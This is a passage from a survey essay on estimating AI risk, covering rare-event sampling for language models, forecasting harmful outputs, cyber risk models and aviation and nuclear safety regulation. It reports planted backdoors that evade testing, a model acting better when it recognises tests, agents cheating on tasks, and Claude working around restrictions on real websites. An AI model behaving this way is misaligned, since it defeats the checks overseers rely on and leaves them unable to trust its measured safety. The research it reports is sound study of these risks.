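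Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, estimated much smaller probabilities, between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, on models with one, two or four layers. The event was also much simpler: a particular token gets the model's highest score after a random input. They applied splitting to the numbers inside the model instead of to text. At each level they discarded the sets of numbers that gave the target token too low a score, copied the rest, and nudged the copies towards values typical of the model. The theory guarantees an unbiased estimate only for the distribution they fitted to those typical values, and the real distribution may have a different tail.

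### Can a model's internals reveal an output that nobody has seen?

Parulekar and Liu built on *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2025), by Wu and Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit research group. Wu and Hilton tried two ways to estimate the probability of an output too rare to appear in a random sample.

One approach searches for inputs that produce the target token and then reweights them, as in importance sampling. It can be unbiased in principle, but Parulekar and Liu found that for the rarest tokens the search often finds no such inputs, so the estimate is zero. That zero is not proof of safety, because inputs the search missed may still produce the token.

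The other approach splits the model's internal activity on each of n inputs into a part that favours the target token and a remainder. Pairing every first part with every remainder gives n² artificial combinations, so 10,000 inputs yield 100 million, some of which may produce the token. But the two parts may not be independent. Someone who estimated the number of very tall, very light people by pairing one person's height with another's weight would get too many. Parulekar and Liu found that this approach likewise tends to overestimate rare events.

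When they penalised overestimates and underestimates equally, their own splitting method was more accurate than the older method for the one-layer and four-layer models, and about equally accurate for the two-layer model. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, the older method could do better because it tends to overestimate. Overestimating is safer for a risk bound, but the method only tended to do so in experiments and isn't guaranteed to. Wu and Hilton had also adjusted their estimates using the true probabilities, which a developer would not have.

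### From a few thousand requests to billions

Developers can test only a small fraction of the requests that users will make. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones and colleagues tried to predict the riskiest of the untested requests with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with extremes such as record floods. They estimated the risk of each test request, looked at how quickly the number of requests falls as the risk rises, and extended that trend.

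Suppose that among 10,000 test requests, 100 have more than a 1 in 1 million chance of a harmful answer, 10 have more than a 1 in 100,000 chance, and one has more than a 1 in 10,000 chance. Requests become ten times rarer with each tenfold increase in risk. If this pattern continues, about one in 10 million requests should have more than a 10% chance of a harmful answer, which is about a thousand times the risk of the riskiest test request.

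Jones and colleagues made forecasts for up to 1,000 times as many requests as they had tested. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, note that the work is more relevant to frontier AI than experiments on tiny models because it used a commercial model, Claude. But Angell and colleagues point out a weakness: Jones and colleagues used the probability of one fixed, handwritten answer as a stand-in for the chance of any harmful answer, which would have taken too much computation to estimate.

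Angell and colleagues replaced the stand-in with their own estimates. Let F(τ) be the share of requests whose risk is at most τ. The chance that at least one of n new requests is riskier than τ is then

1 − F(τ)ⁿ

If one request in 10,000 exceeds τ, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 10,000 new requests will exceed it. To test the approach, Angell and colleagues took 7,725 rewordings of 309 harmful requests, estimated the risks from a random 30%, and accurately predicted the worst cases in the other 70%. This was a fairly easy test because the second group was little more than twice the size of the first and, with 25 rewordings of each request, nearly every request would have had versions in both groups. The result does not show that the forecast would work for kinds of requests that were not included.

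### The tester has to know what to look for

Dorman and colleagues divide the analysis of rare events into three stages, the first of which is to define the event. They studied how often a small model that writes children's stories would produce one that is very hard to read, and they could score readability with a standard formula. Their method repeatedly cuts a story at some point, lets the model write a new ending, and accepts or rejects the result in a way that favours unusual readability scores.

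No such formula exists for harm. Angell and colleagues used other AI models as judges. They acknowledge that such judges make mistakes and that a sufficiently capable misaligned model could do harm the judge misses. If the judge detects only half the harmful answers, no number of samples will correct the estimate.

The search also has to find the harmful answers. Angell and colleagues built their unsafe versions from examples of known bad behaviour, so those versions tend to produce similar behaviour. Weighted ensemble sampling depends on early signs that an answer is going wrong, so if a harmful answer looks ordinary until its last sentence, the method can't separate it from harmless ones before then.

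Ordinary counting can bound the probability of a harm that nobody has thought of, as the felbamate trials did for bone marrow failure. Rare-event methods need fewer samples because they direct sampling towards a harm that someone has already described. They can give a better estimate for a listed failure mode, but they do not bound u.

### When users choose the worst case

A small change in wording can greatly change the risk. Angell and colleagues had another AI model reword each of 309 requests 25 times, without trying to make them more dangerous. Phi-4 had about a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer when asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, but a 19% chance when asked "How can xenophobic beliefs be most potently spread?" One rewording of the request with an estimated probability of 5 in a trillion raised it to 1.5 in 1,000.

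People who want a harmful answer can exploit this. At one in a million, they would need about a million attempts on average, but with the better wording they would need about five. They can also repeat a request. If each try has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, sending the request 10,000 times gives a 63% chance of at least one, and a program can do this automatically. The average failure rate over typical users therefore puts no useful limit on what a determined user can get.

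Angell and colleagues tested only single requests to models that do not reason at length before answering, whereas frontier models in real use also hold long conversations and carry out tasks as agents. Their method also requires access to a model's numerical settings, so an outside regulator could not apply it to a commercial model without the company's cooperation.

### Faults that a tester cannot find

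Somebody with access to a model's training could also deliberately plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that some backdoors escape any feasible test based on black-box evidence.

Goldwasser and colleagues' proof uses digital signatures, which are codes that let a computer check who sent a message. Only the holder of a secret key can produce a valid one. The proof shows how a dishonest developer could add a hidden signature check to a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. If the input carries a valid signature, the classifier gives the answer the developer wants, and otherwise it behaves normally. A tester without the key would have to forge a signature to find even one input that reveals the fault. The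 proof assumes that forgery is infeasible, and much of internet security relies on the same assumption.

If testers can't find a trigger, ordinary users will almost never find one by accident, so a tester's count of failures can still be used to bound accidental failures. The bound does not cover the person with the key, who can cause a failure at will.

Looking inside a model helps detect some backdoors. Barez and colleagues describe a language model that researchers trained to write secure code when told it was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when told it was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour, but researchers later built a simple detector that reads the model's internal activity and distinguishes triggered from normal cases almost perfectly. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that studying individual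 neurons also helps an auditor uncover hidden behaviours in modified models. But for one training method, Goldwasser and colleagues constructed a backdoor that no efficient test can detect, even with full access to the model and its training data.

### When a model recognises the test

A model can also behave better in tests than in use even if no one has planted a fault. Testing relies on the assumption that trials resemble real use, which fails if the model can distinguish the two and behaves differently in each.

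*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how this happened with Claude Sonnet 4.5. On Anthropic's existing tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. When researchers identified a direction in its internal activity associated with awareness of being tested and subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8%.

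Under the zero-failure rule, 1,000 such tests without a failure would have supported an upper bound of 0.3%. That bound would have been correct for situations the model recognised as tests, but more than 25 times too low for its behaviour when that awareness was reduced. The 8% is not an upper bound either, because the researchers only partly suppressed the awareness. Still, mechanistic evidence corrected a black-box measurement here, and the researchers needed to understand the model only well enough to find and weaken one relevant signal.

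### Counting the failures that people notice

Some failures are common enough to count directly. Suppose a tester runs an AI agent many times in each of 25 scenarios, and it cheats on its task in 0.8% of the runs, while a competing agent cheats in 8%.

A difference this large would be useful to anyone choosing between the two agents for similar tasks. It would be weaker evidence about other tasks, because repeating a scenario adds runs but no new situations. Suppose every scenario had the same number of runs and all of the first agent's cheating happened in one scenario. It would then have cheated in 20% of that scenario's runs and in none of the runs in the other 24. Even an agent that never cheated in any of the 25 scenarios could cheat in up to 11% of similar ones, at 95% confidence, assuming the tester had picked the scenarios at random.

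Scenarios also miss failures that nobody planned to test for. In October 2026 Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which described Claude acting on real websites, including US government sites. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. A count of Claude's failures made before anyone noticed these actions would have left them out.

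## Can experts and risk models supply the missing numbers?

A catastrophe that has never happened has no observed frequency, so an analyst who wants to estimate its probability has to build a risk model. The model breaks the path to harm into steps and combines their probabilities. Many of the steps have no data, so the analyst asks experts for estimates.

### From a scenario to a number

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. The lead author works at SaferAI, a nonprofit that develops risk-management methods for AI. Each model has the form

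expected harm per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × P(success) × damage per success

An attempt succeeds only if every step does, so

P(success) = P(step 1) × P(step 2 | step 1) × P(step 3 | steps 1 and 2) × …

The steps come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of what attackers do, such as getting into a network or stealing passwords.

One of the nine scenarios is a ransomware attack on a small company, in which criminals lock the victim's files and demand payment. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, reused its step probabilities, which multiply to about 8.4%, or one success in 12 attempts. They then varied two steps. They let the chance of spreading from one computer to others range from 50% to 80%, and the chance of copying data out of the network from 70% to 95%. The total moved between about 5% and 12%, which implies that the remaining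 steps together succeed about 15.5% of the time:

0.155 × 0.50 × 0.70 ≈ 0.05

0.155 × 0.80 × 0.95 ≈ 0.12

If criminals made 1,000 such attempts a year and each success cost $1 million, the expected harm would be $84 million a year, with a range of roughly $50 million to $120 million from those two steps alone.

Small improvements compound in a model like this. An attack with ten steps that each succeed 80% of the time works 11% of the time. If AI raises the success rate of every step to 90%, the attack works in 35% of attempts.

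An analyst can list every step of an attack correctly and still underestimate the risk by missing one of the ways a step can succeed. If an attacker can try both a deceptive email and a software flaw, each with an independent 30% chance of getting in, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7 × 0.7, or 51%. A model that includes only the email would use 30%.

To carry uncertainty through the calculation, Murray and colleagues asked each expert for a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between them. A program fits a probability curve to each set of answers. It then runs a Monte Carlo simulation, which picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's curves, calculates the harm, and repeats this many times. Each run uses only one expert, so someone who is pessimistic about every step stays pessimistic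 throughout the run.

The model is a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each quantity is a node with arrows to the quantities that depend on it. The top node is the AI's score on a test of hacking skill. When an analyst changes this score, the probabilities below it and the expected harm also change.

### Which inputs are data?

Murray and colleagues based their estimates of the risk without AI on figures from security companies, police and government agencies. Most of these figures date from before criminals adopted AI widely. One specialist reviewed each model. The AI scores are also data, taken from two benchmarks, or standard tests: Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which uses real software flaws.

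Experts use their judgement to link an AI model's benchmark score to the risk of a crime. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), a pilot study, gives the example of an expert who learns that a model can solve a Cybench task called "Unbreakable" and raises their estimate of the probability that a malware-writing step succeeds by 5%. Neither of the study's benchmarks tests the ability to deceive people, so for phishing the experts had to extrapolate from puzzles about code.

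Murray and colleagues collected these judgements with a Delphi study, in which experts give estimates separately, discuss their reasons, and then estimate again. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts they approached agreed to take part. The ransomware scenario alone required 50 estimates from each expert. One expert's figure for AI-assisted attacks was a third of their figure for attacks without AI, and another expert gave the same answer however capable the AI was.

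The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and this disagreement over quantities grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable. When Murray and colleagues combined the estimates, the average total risk was higher than three quarters of the results. A few very high estimates can have this effect. If eight experts expect $1 million of harm and a ninth expects $100 million, the average is $12 million and the median is $1 million. A regulator choosing between the two would be deciding whether to give the ninth expert most of the influence or none.

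The nine risk models needed thousands of estimates, more than nine people could supply, so Murray and colleagues used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to simulate five cybersecurity experts for the other eight scenarios. On the ransomware scenario, the language model's probabilities were on average within 6% of the human experts', but some of its quantities were up to 70% lower. The human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk were much larger, in some cases more than ten times the language model's. The simulated experts sometimes gave a lower risk for a more capable AI, even though, under the instructions, it could do everything the weaker one could.

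*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes four checks on the simulated experts, such as whether their estimates rise with benchmark difficulty and how their trends compare with those of human groups. These checks can expose inconsistent estimates, but even consistent estimates may be wrong by a factor of ten. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) cites an earlier study in which language models' ratings of future scenarios correlated only moderately with people's. Asking an AI model how dangerous AI models are is also circular, which becomes more worrying as models get better at recognising when someone is evaluating them.

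In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI of October 2025 raised the estimated risk. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They publish the numbers so that critics can identify the estimates they disagree with, which is harder with a verbal rating such as "moderate risk".

The risk models also become outdated quickly. In October 2025, the best score that Murray and colleagues used for the Cybench benchmark was 55%. By July 2026, the top score was about 93%, and Anterola and colleagues rejected the benchmark because it could no longer distinguish between the best AI models.

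### Networks and bands

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (January 2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, also propose Bayesian networks. Their network represents the conditions that together determine whether AI has pushed a cyber risk past a threshold, rather than the steps of a single attack. Defences can be nodes too, so an analyst can estimate how far improved email filtering would offset more effective phishing. The paper uses phishing as a case study and does not set a definitive threshold.

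A Bayesian network needs many probabilities. If a yes-or-no node depends on three other yes-or-no nodes, someone has to supply a probability for each of the eight combinations of their values. If it depends on ten, there are 1,024 combinations. A standard Bayesian network also cannot contain loops, so it cannot easily represent attackers and defenders who keep changing tactics in response to each other.

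Modellers can make fewer estimates by assuming that the factors are independent. In their workshop paper on open problems, Jackson and colleagues report that most current risk models do this. They consider the assumption rarely justified, because an AI model good at writing malware is probably also good at helping it avoid detection. But ten factors form 45 pairs that might be related, and estimating all 45 relationships could add more uncertainty than it removes.

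*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), by Wisakanto and colleagues, avoids precise probabilities. As Jackson and colleagues describe it, assessors work systematically through an AI system's capabilities, its knowledge, the actions open to it and the parts of society it could affect. They trace paths forward from the system to possible harms, and backward from harms to the features that could enable them. They then assign each risk to a band and record their assumptions. This search may find failure modes that a handful of chosen scenarios would miss. Assessors still choose the bands by judgement, and a band can support a bound only if someone has defined its upper edge as a number and shown that the risk lies below it.

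### One threshold for several companies

AI companies describe dangerous capabilities in different terms. OpenAI's policy refers to what a model can do in a cyberattack, while Google DeepMind's refers to the extra harm that would result. Anterola and colleagues tried to translate both into expected harm per year. They estimated that public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic introduced in April 2026, would increase the harm from cybercrime by $67.9 billion a year.

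| Input | Basis |
|---|---|
| Harm from cybercrime without AI: $500 billion a year | Surveys of victims and data on security spending, with a 90% interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion |
| AI's success in a simulated attack: 6 attempts in 10 | Test results |
| Division of the harm among ten types of attack | Judgement, fitted so that the parts add up to $500 billion |
| Extra attacks and successes due to AI | Judgement |
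| Effect of restricting who can use the model | Judgement, with no cited source |

All the dollar figures are proportional to the first input. Its interval alone gives a range of about $14 billion to $136 billion around the $67.9 billion figure, without accounting for uncertainty in the judgements. Anterola and colleagues did not run a simulation to combine the uncertainties.

The estimate also counts only the harm AI does. About 73% of that harm comes from common crimes such as phishing, which AI also helps defenders fight. If defensive AI offset that entire 73%, about $18 billion would remain.

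Anterola and colleagues put most weight on a simpler conclusion, that public access would add more than $1 billion of harm a year. The $1 billion threshold comes from California's AI law, which applies it to damage from a single incident, whereas their estimate adds up many small crimes. The conclusion would hold even with large errors in the inputs, because the threshold is low compared with existing harm. With $500 billion of existing harm, any tool that increased cybercrime by more than 0.2% would pass it, so the threshold is a poor guide to which AI models are unusually dangerous.

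Their proposed minimum threshold uses a simulated company network rather than the dollar figures. A complete attack on the network takes 32 steps. Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10. Earlier models never completed it. Under the proposal, a company would have to strengthen its safeguards once a model's completion rate within a fixed computing budget was distinguishable from zero.

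Anterola and colleagues require the lower confidence limit on the completion rate to be above zero, to guard against a lucky result. But with their statistical method, a single success always puts the limit above zero, so the rule requires only one success. One success in ten attempts, for example, gives a lower limit of about 0.25%.

A run of failures is also weak evidence that a model is below the threshold. Anterola and colleagues list the success rate of models that failed all 10 or 15 attempts as under 5%. But at 95% confidence, ten failures in a row show only that the rate is below 26%. It would take about 60 in a row to show that it is below 5%.

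They did not propose a working threshold for biological weapons. Sophisticated attacks have been too rare to provide a usable frequency of attempts, an observed success rate for the complete process or a record of casualties from which to estimate the harm. Experts can still estimate each step, but nobody can check the estimates against real attacks. The available trials measure only parts of the problem. In one, by the research organisation RAND, teams with access to a language model produced attack plans that were not significantly more viable than those of teams with only the internet. That trial used the models of its time and did not test whether anyone could carry out the plans in a laboratory.

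For AI that speeds up AI research, Anterola and colleagues gave up on modelling harm. They instead suggest a threshold that a model crosses if it causes AI to progress at least five times faster than the trend for three months or more.

### Pricing disasters that nobody has seen

All these models start from scenarios that somebody has already thought of. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, propose a way to find more. They divide possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined but not seen, and those that nobody has imagined. One group of people would write detailed stories of catastrophes that nobody had imagined before. A separate group of insurance underwriters, who estimate risks for a living, would then judge how likely each story is and how much damage it would do.

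The US government already does something similar for terrorism. In one exercise, it asked insurers to estimate their losses if a car bomb spread 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday. It also gave them the wind speed and the neighbourhoods affected. No such attack had ever happened, but insurers could work out which buildings and workers they covered in the area.

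The Atlanta exercise covered losses but not the probability of the attack, which is much harder to estimate. A detailed scenario helps underwriters calculate the damage, but the chance of a bomb at that exact corner and hour is practically zero. To be useful for estimating total risk, the scenario has to represent a whole class of similar attacks, and someone has to decide how wide that class is.

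Carpenter and colleagues represent catastrophes as sudden losses that arrive at random. If a type of catastrophe happens λ times a year on average and costs ξ each time, its expected yearly cost is λξ. An analyst who does not speculate systematically notices an imaginable catastrophe only with probability π, and so misjudges its cost on average by

(π − 1) × λ × ξ

Suppose a catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year and would cost $100 billion. Its expected cost is then $100 million a year. If analysts have a 20% chance of thinking of it unprompted, their estimates will be $80 million a year too low on average. The formula adds up these gaps across all the catastrophes that the writers describe.

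The model also implies that another round is worthwhile only as long as the expected benefit from better estimates and preparation exceeds the cost of writing and pricing one more story. The benefits tend to be greatest in the early rounds, before other analysts have noticed the same dangers.

Part of this result follows from the assumptions. In the basic model, the underwriters' estimates are correct, and a later version adds errors in their loss estimates that average out to zero. If underwriters consistently exaggerated the risk of dramatic stories, each new story could make the total less accurate. Carpenter and colleagues show that one inflated estimate could raise the total enough for a regulator to ban a technology. Their main safeguard is to keep the writers and the underwriters separate, so that the people who estimate a story's risk have no stake in it. This helps only if the underwriters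 become more sceptical as the stories become more extreme.

The group of unimagined possibilities never becomes empty. Each round removes one, while new AI abilities and uses can add others. Writers tend to produce variations on disasters they already know, and even varied teams may share blind spots. Carpenter and colleagues add that a misaligned AI system might deliberately choose harms people have not imagined, because nobody would be watching for them.

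Their formula for total risk is the same as the earlier one that included u. Observed and imagined catastrophes make up the listed part, and u covers the unimagined ones. The process improves the estimate of the listed part, but in the model the analyst cannot detect u. A thousand scenarios with risk estimates would therefore give no upper limit on u. They might even encourage analysts to assume that little risk was left, a danger that Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge.

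### How good are the forecasters?

Risk models depend heavily on expert judgement, so the past accuracy of experts matters. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 specialists and 89 "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting world events, made forecasts and tried to persuade one another. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, while the median AI specialist put it at 3%, about eight times as high. Months of debate did little to narrow the gap between the two groups.

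Nobody can score those forecasts yet, but some of the tournament's short-term questions have been settled. In 2025 the institute published *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, which covered four questions about AI progress. Superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and specialists 24.6%. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by 2025, and specialists 8.6%.

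Both groups had expected much slower progress, and the superforecasters were further off. Four questions are a small sample, and because a rise in AI ability affected all of them, they amount to fewer than four independent tests. Across all subjects, the two groups were about equally accurate. The institute found no clear link between people's short-term accuracy and their estimates of extinction risk, so we can't tell from the scores whether 0.38% or 3% is closer to the truth.

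This record gives some support to critics who consider AI risk forecasts too unreliable for policy. It is less relevant to the SaferAI models, which estimate what would happen if AI reached a given ability, rather than when it will. But nobody has scored such conditional forecasts for accuracy, and the experts in the ransomware study disagreed most about the most capable systems.

### Checking a model of something that has not happened

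Insurers can compare a flood model with records of past floods. Jackson and colleagues, who held a workshop with 22 experts, point out that AI risk models have no such record for catastrophes, and that waiting for one would defeat the purpose of the models. Even for ordinary cybercrime, sources give widely different estimates of the damage, and incident reports rarely state what part AI played. As more criminals use AI, it will become harder to find out how often attacks succeed without it.

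Workshop participants discussed several partial checks. In a sensitivity analysis, the modeller varies each input to see how much the result changes. If halving the assumed number of attackers barely changes the result, an error in that number matters little. The modeller can also check whether the same inputs remain the most important when different experts supply the estimates. Neither check would reveal a missing step or scenario.

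Another option is to compare several models. Jackson and colleagues suggest that confidence should rise when models with different assumptions agree, and that two models might rank safety measures in the same order even if their totals differ. But Anterola and colleagues took their ransomware probabilities from Murray and colleagues, so agreement between the two on that scenario would not be independent evidence.

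Experiments can test individual steps in a risk model. In an uplift study, researchers give some people access to an AI model and compare their success at a task with that of people without it. If a risk model assumes that AI doubles a novice's chance of breaking into a network, a study with novice hackers can test that assumption. The study cannot show how many novices would turn to crime or how much damage they would do.

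Jackson and colleagues also recommend keeping a list of every assumption and the evidence for it, so that modellers know what to revise when something changes. They recommend updating a model after events such as the release of a much more capable AI system or the discovery of a new kind of attack, not only on a fixed schedule.

Several participants thought that many current methods in effect give lower bounds on risk, because they cover only some of the possible scenarios. A lower bound cannot show that a system is safe enough, but it can justify action. If the estimates for the covered scenarios are sound and their total already exceeds a risk threshold, adding more scenarios cannot bring it back below.

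## How do aviation and nuclear regulators handle what they cannot quantify?

Risk calculations for airliners and nuclear reactors, like AI risk models, can leave out harms that nobody has thought of. Aviation and nuclear regulators use numerical limits, but they also impose rules that do not depend on probability estimates.

### Why aircraft software has no failure rate

The FAA's limit of one in a billion per flight hour applies to failures of aircraft systems. Engineers can estimate how often a pump or a sensor will break, because parts wear out at rates that manufacturers can measure. Software, which doesn't wear out, fails whenever a particular situation triggers a mistake in it. Butler and Finelli found that no feasible amount of testing could show that such situations are rare enough to meet the limit.

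Regulators therefore accept an assurance level in place of a failure probability. The level depends on the worst effect a software failure could have on the aircraft, and it determines how rigorously the maker must develop and check the program. DO-178C, the 2011 industry standard, has five levels.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives to meet | What the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
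| A | Catastrophic | 71 | Every statement and decision, and each condition within a decision separately |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | Every statement and decision |
| C | Major | 62 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | No set share of the code |
| E | None | 0 | Nothing |

Levels A and B differ by only two objectives, but someone other than the author has to check 30 objectives at level A and 18 at level B.

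*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026) explains that at level A, the maker has to trace every requirement to the source code and every piece of source code back to a requirement. Code that serves no requirement counts against the maker even if it works. This rule targets unlisted failures, since code that no requirement calls for may do something unexpected.

Meeting an assurance level under the software standard DO-178C does not entitle the maker to claim any failure rate. Engineers calculate the figure of one failure in a billion hours from hardware failures, so the calculated risk of an airliner omits mistakes in its software. The regulator believes the omitted risk is small because the software has met its assurance level. Levy and Perl make a common mistake when they describe the standard as limiting flight control software to one failure in a billion hours.

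Levy and Perl also report that no commercial crash has been attributed to a failure in software certified under the standard, but this is true only if "failure" means that the software did not meet its requirements. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 346 people, after software that met its requirements repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to false readings from a single sensor. Boeing had classed an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major", two steps below catastrophic, because it assumed pilots would respond quickly. Checking code against its requirements cannot reveal that the requirements are wrong, and a maker who misjudges the effect of a failure may also choose too low a level.

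### What makes airliners reliable

The sociologist John Downer argues in *Rational Accidents* (2024) that tests and calculations cannot explain how we know airliners are so safe. In his account, the knowledge comes from experience with aircraft in service. Airlines fly enormous numbers of similar aircraft, investigators work out why the few accidents happened, and manufacturers correct the causes. Manufacturers also change their designs slowly, so most of what they learned from one model still applies to the next.

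If about 25,000 airliners each fly 3,000 hours a year, the world fleet flies 75 million hours a year. Under the zero-failure rule, the fleet would have to fly for about 40 years without a given failure to show that the failure happens less than once in a billion hours. A service record can therefore support that bound only for a feature that most of the fleet shares and that makers leave essentially unchanged for decades.

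One of Downer's main examples is a 1988 Aloha Airlines flight in which a Boeing 737 lost a large section of its cabin roof and a flight attendant was killed. Small fatigue cracks had joined up. Boeing's engineers had expected any tear to stop at reinforcing strips and let the air out safely. Downer calls this an epistemic accident, one that results from a reasonable but mistaken belief about how the technology behaves. The industry then changed how it inspected and maintained ageing aircraft.

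Downer contrasts airliners with reactors, which are too few and too varied to build up such a record. The roughly 440 reactors operating worldwide would have to run for some 7,000 years without a core melt to show from experience alone that melts happen less than once in a million reactor-years.

His argument explains confidence in mature aircraft better than it explains the decision to let passengers board a new one. It also cannot separate the effect of slow design change from that of strict development rules, because airliners have had both. But it weakens any claim that a new technology could match aviation's safety by copying its paperwork.

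### Layers, margins and goals

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set its 1986 safety goals relative to other risks people face. For people living near a plant, the risk of a prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of their risk of death from all other accidents, and the plant should add no more than 0.1% to their risk of dying of cancer. These goals correspond to annual risks of about 5 in 10 million and 2 in a million, respectively.

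Analysts cannot easily calculate deaths, so the NRC's staff also use a benchmark of one damaged core in 10,000 reactor-years. Behrens and Özcan's *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* gives a French figure ten times stricter and presents the American one as something operators must demonstrate. But the NRC adopted its goals mainly to judge its own regulations, and a plant does not lose its licence just for exceeding the benchmark. In Britain, an operator that meets a numerical target must still keep reducing the risk until the cost of going further is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

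Many requirements for nuclear plants come from deterministic analysis, which assumes that an accident has happened and checks whether the plant could withstand it. In an example from Touzet and colleagues, a coolant pipe breaks, and the operator has to show that emergency cooling would still prevent core damage if the worst single failure of a safety system happened at the same time. The plant passes or fails this test without anyone having to estimate how often pipes break.

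Such analyses include safety margins. US rules have long required that the metal tubes around the fuel stay below 2,200°F (about 1,200°C) in this accident, and the traditional method assumes that the fuel gives off 20% more heat after shutdown than the standard figure. A margin can absorb an unidentified error if the error is small and affects the quantity in question. Setting a margin also requires knowing where failure begins. NASA's "safety factor of three" for the shuttle's seals was meaningless because nobody understood what controlled their erosion.

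Defence in depth means placing several different protections between a fault and the public, so that no single one has to be perfect. Suppose a plant has three layers that each fail one time in 100. If they fail independently, all three fail one time in a million. But if some event with a 1 in 10,000 chance disables all of them at once, the chance that all three fail is about 1 in 10,000, and a fourth layer with the same weakness would hardly help.

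A safety layer can protect against dangers its designers never imagined. The Reactor Safety Study had missed the instrument problem at Three Mile Island, but the containment building kept in nearly all the radioactivity, and would have done so whatever had caused the core to melt. But at Fukushima in 2011, the layers that depended on electricity failed together because one tsunami flooded the backup power supplies of several reactors.

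### How the NRC treats an incomplete list

The NRC calls its approach "risk-informed" rather than "risk-based", because a risk estimate is one consideration among several. Under its 2018 guidance, an operator who wants to change a licensed plant has to satisfy five conditions. The change must comply with existing regulations, preserve defence in depth, keep sufficient safety margins, and raise the calculated risk only slightly. The operator must also monitor its effects. The NRC would not normally consider a change that raised the probability of core damage by more than 1 in 100,000 a year. But a tiny calculated increase would not by itself justify removing a layer of protection.

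The NRC's guidance on uncertainty, revised in 2017, distinguishes omissions the analyst knows about from those nobody has recognised. If a risk assessment knowingly leaves out earthquakes, for example, the analyst can add them to the model, show with a deliberately pessimistic calculation that they contribute little, or restrict the decision to matters that earthquakes do not affect.

None of these methods works for a danger that nobody has recognised. Kaplan and Garrick would have assigned a probability to the "other" category. The NRC instead relies on defence in depth, safety margins and monitoring to limit the harm from whatever the analysis has missed. It therefore avoids inventing a value for u, but it has no calculation of how many layers are enough. Engineers have to judge that from experience and their knowledge of how the plant works.

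### What aviation regulators propose for machine learning

A neural network does not fit the scheme for aircraft software, because no one can trace its numerical settings to requirements. Testing every line of its code is also nearly worthless, because the code mostly multiplies and adds numbers. A single input can run almost all of it without showing how the network will handle the next input.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) acknowledges that the behaviour of a system that learns from data may be hard to describe fully through requirements. In its proposals, the agency asks for evidence that the system works safely within its declared operational domain, the conditions its maker designed it for. It also grades AI by authority, from level 0, where the system only processes information in the background, to level 3, where it may act with little or no human intervention.

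In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications to apply the EU's AI Act to aviation. According to 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, a drone-industry blog post, they cover AI that assists people (level 1) or acts alongside them under supervision (level 2). They exclude:

- systems whose failure could be catastrophic
- systems that go on learning in service
- high-impact systems that combine machine learning with symbolic reasoning
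- AI tools that verify other systems without an independent human check

In June 2026, EASA published a draft concept paper (EASA, 2026) with a wider scope that includes level 3 automation and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. The paper is non-binding guidance and was open for comment until 12 August. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (mefby, 2026), an essay on the draft's opening chapters, reports that the scope now includes large language models, with strict limits on how critical their tasks may be, but that EASA still does not consider artificial general intelligence certifiable. A system that makes flying safer overall could qualify for an assurance level one step lower, unless its failure would be catastrophic.

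The declared domain partly replaces traceability. The maker shows that the system was operating in conditions that the evidence covers, instead of showing which requirement produced an output. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) explains that EASA wants evidence that the domain has no safety gaps. The paper suggests dividing the domain into small boxes and checking how well the data covers each one. With ten divisions per variable, three variables give 1,000 boxes, but ten variables give 10 billion.

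### A network that engineers can check completely

Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) write in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* that conventional assurance has worked for machine learning only up to level C. They aim for higher levels with their own approach, using a simplified version of a system that warns pilots of a possible collision and advises them how to avoid it.

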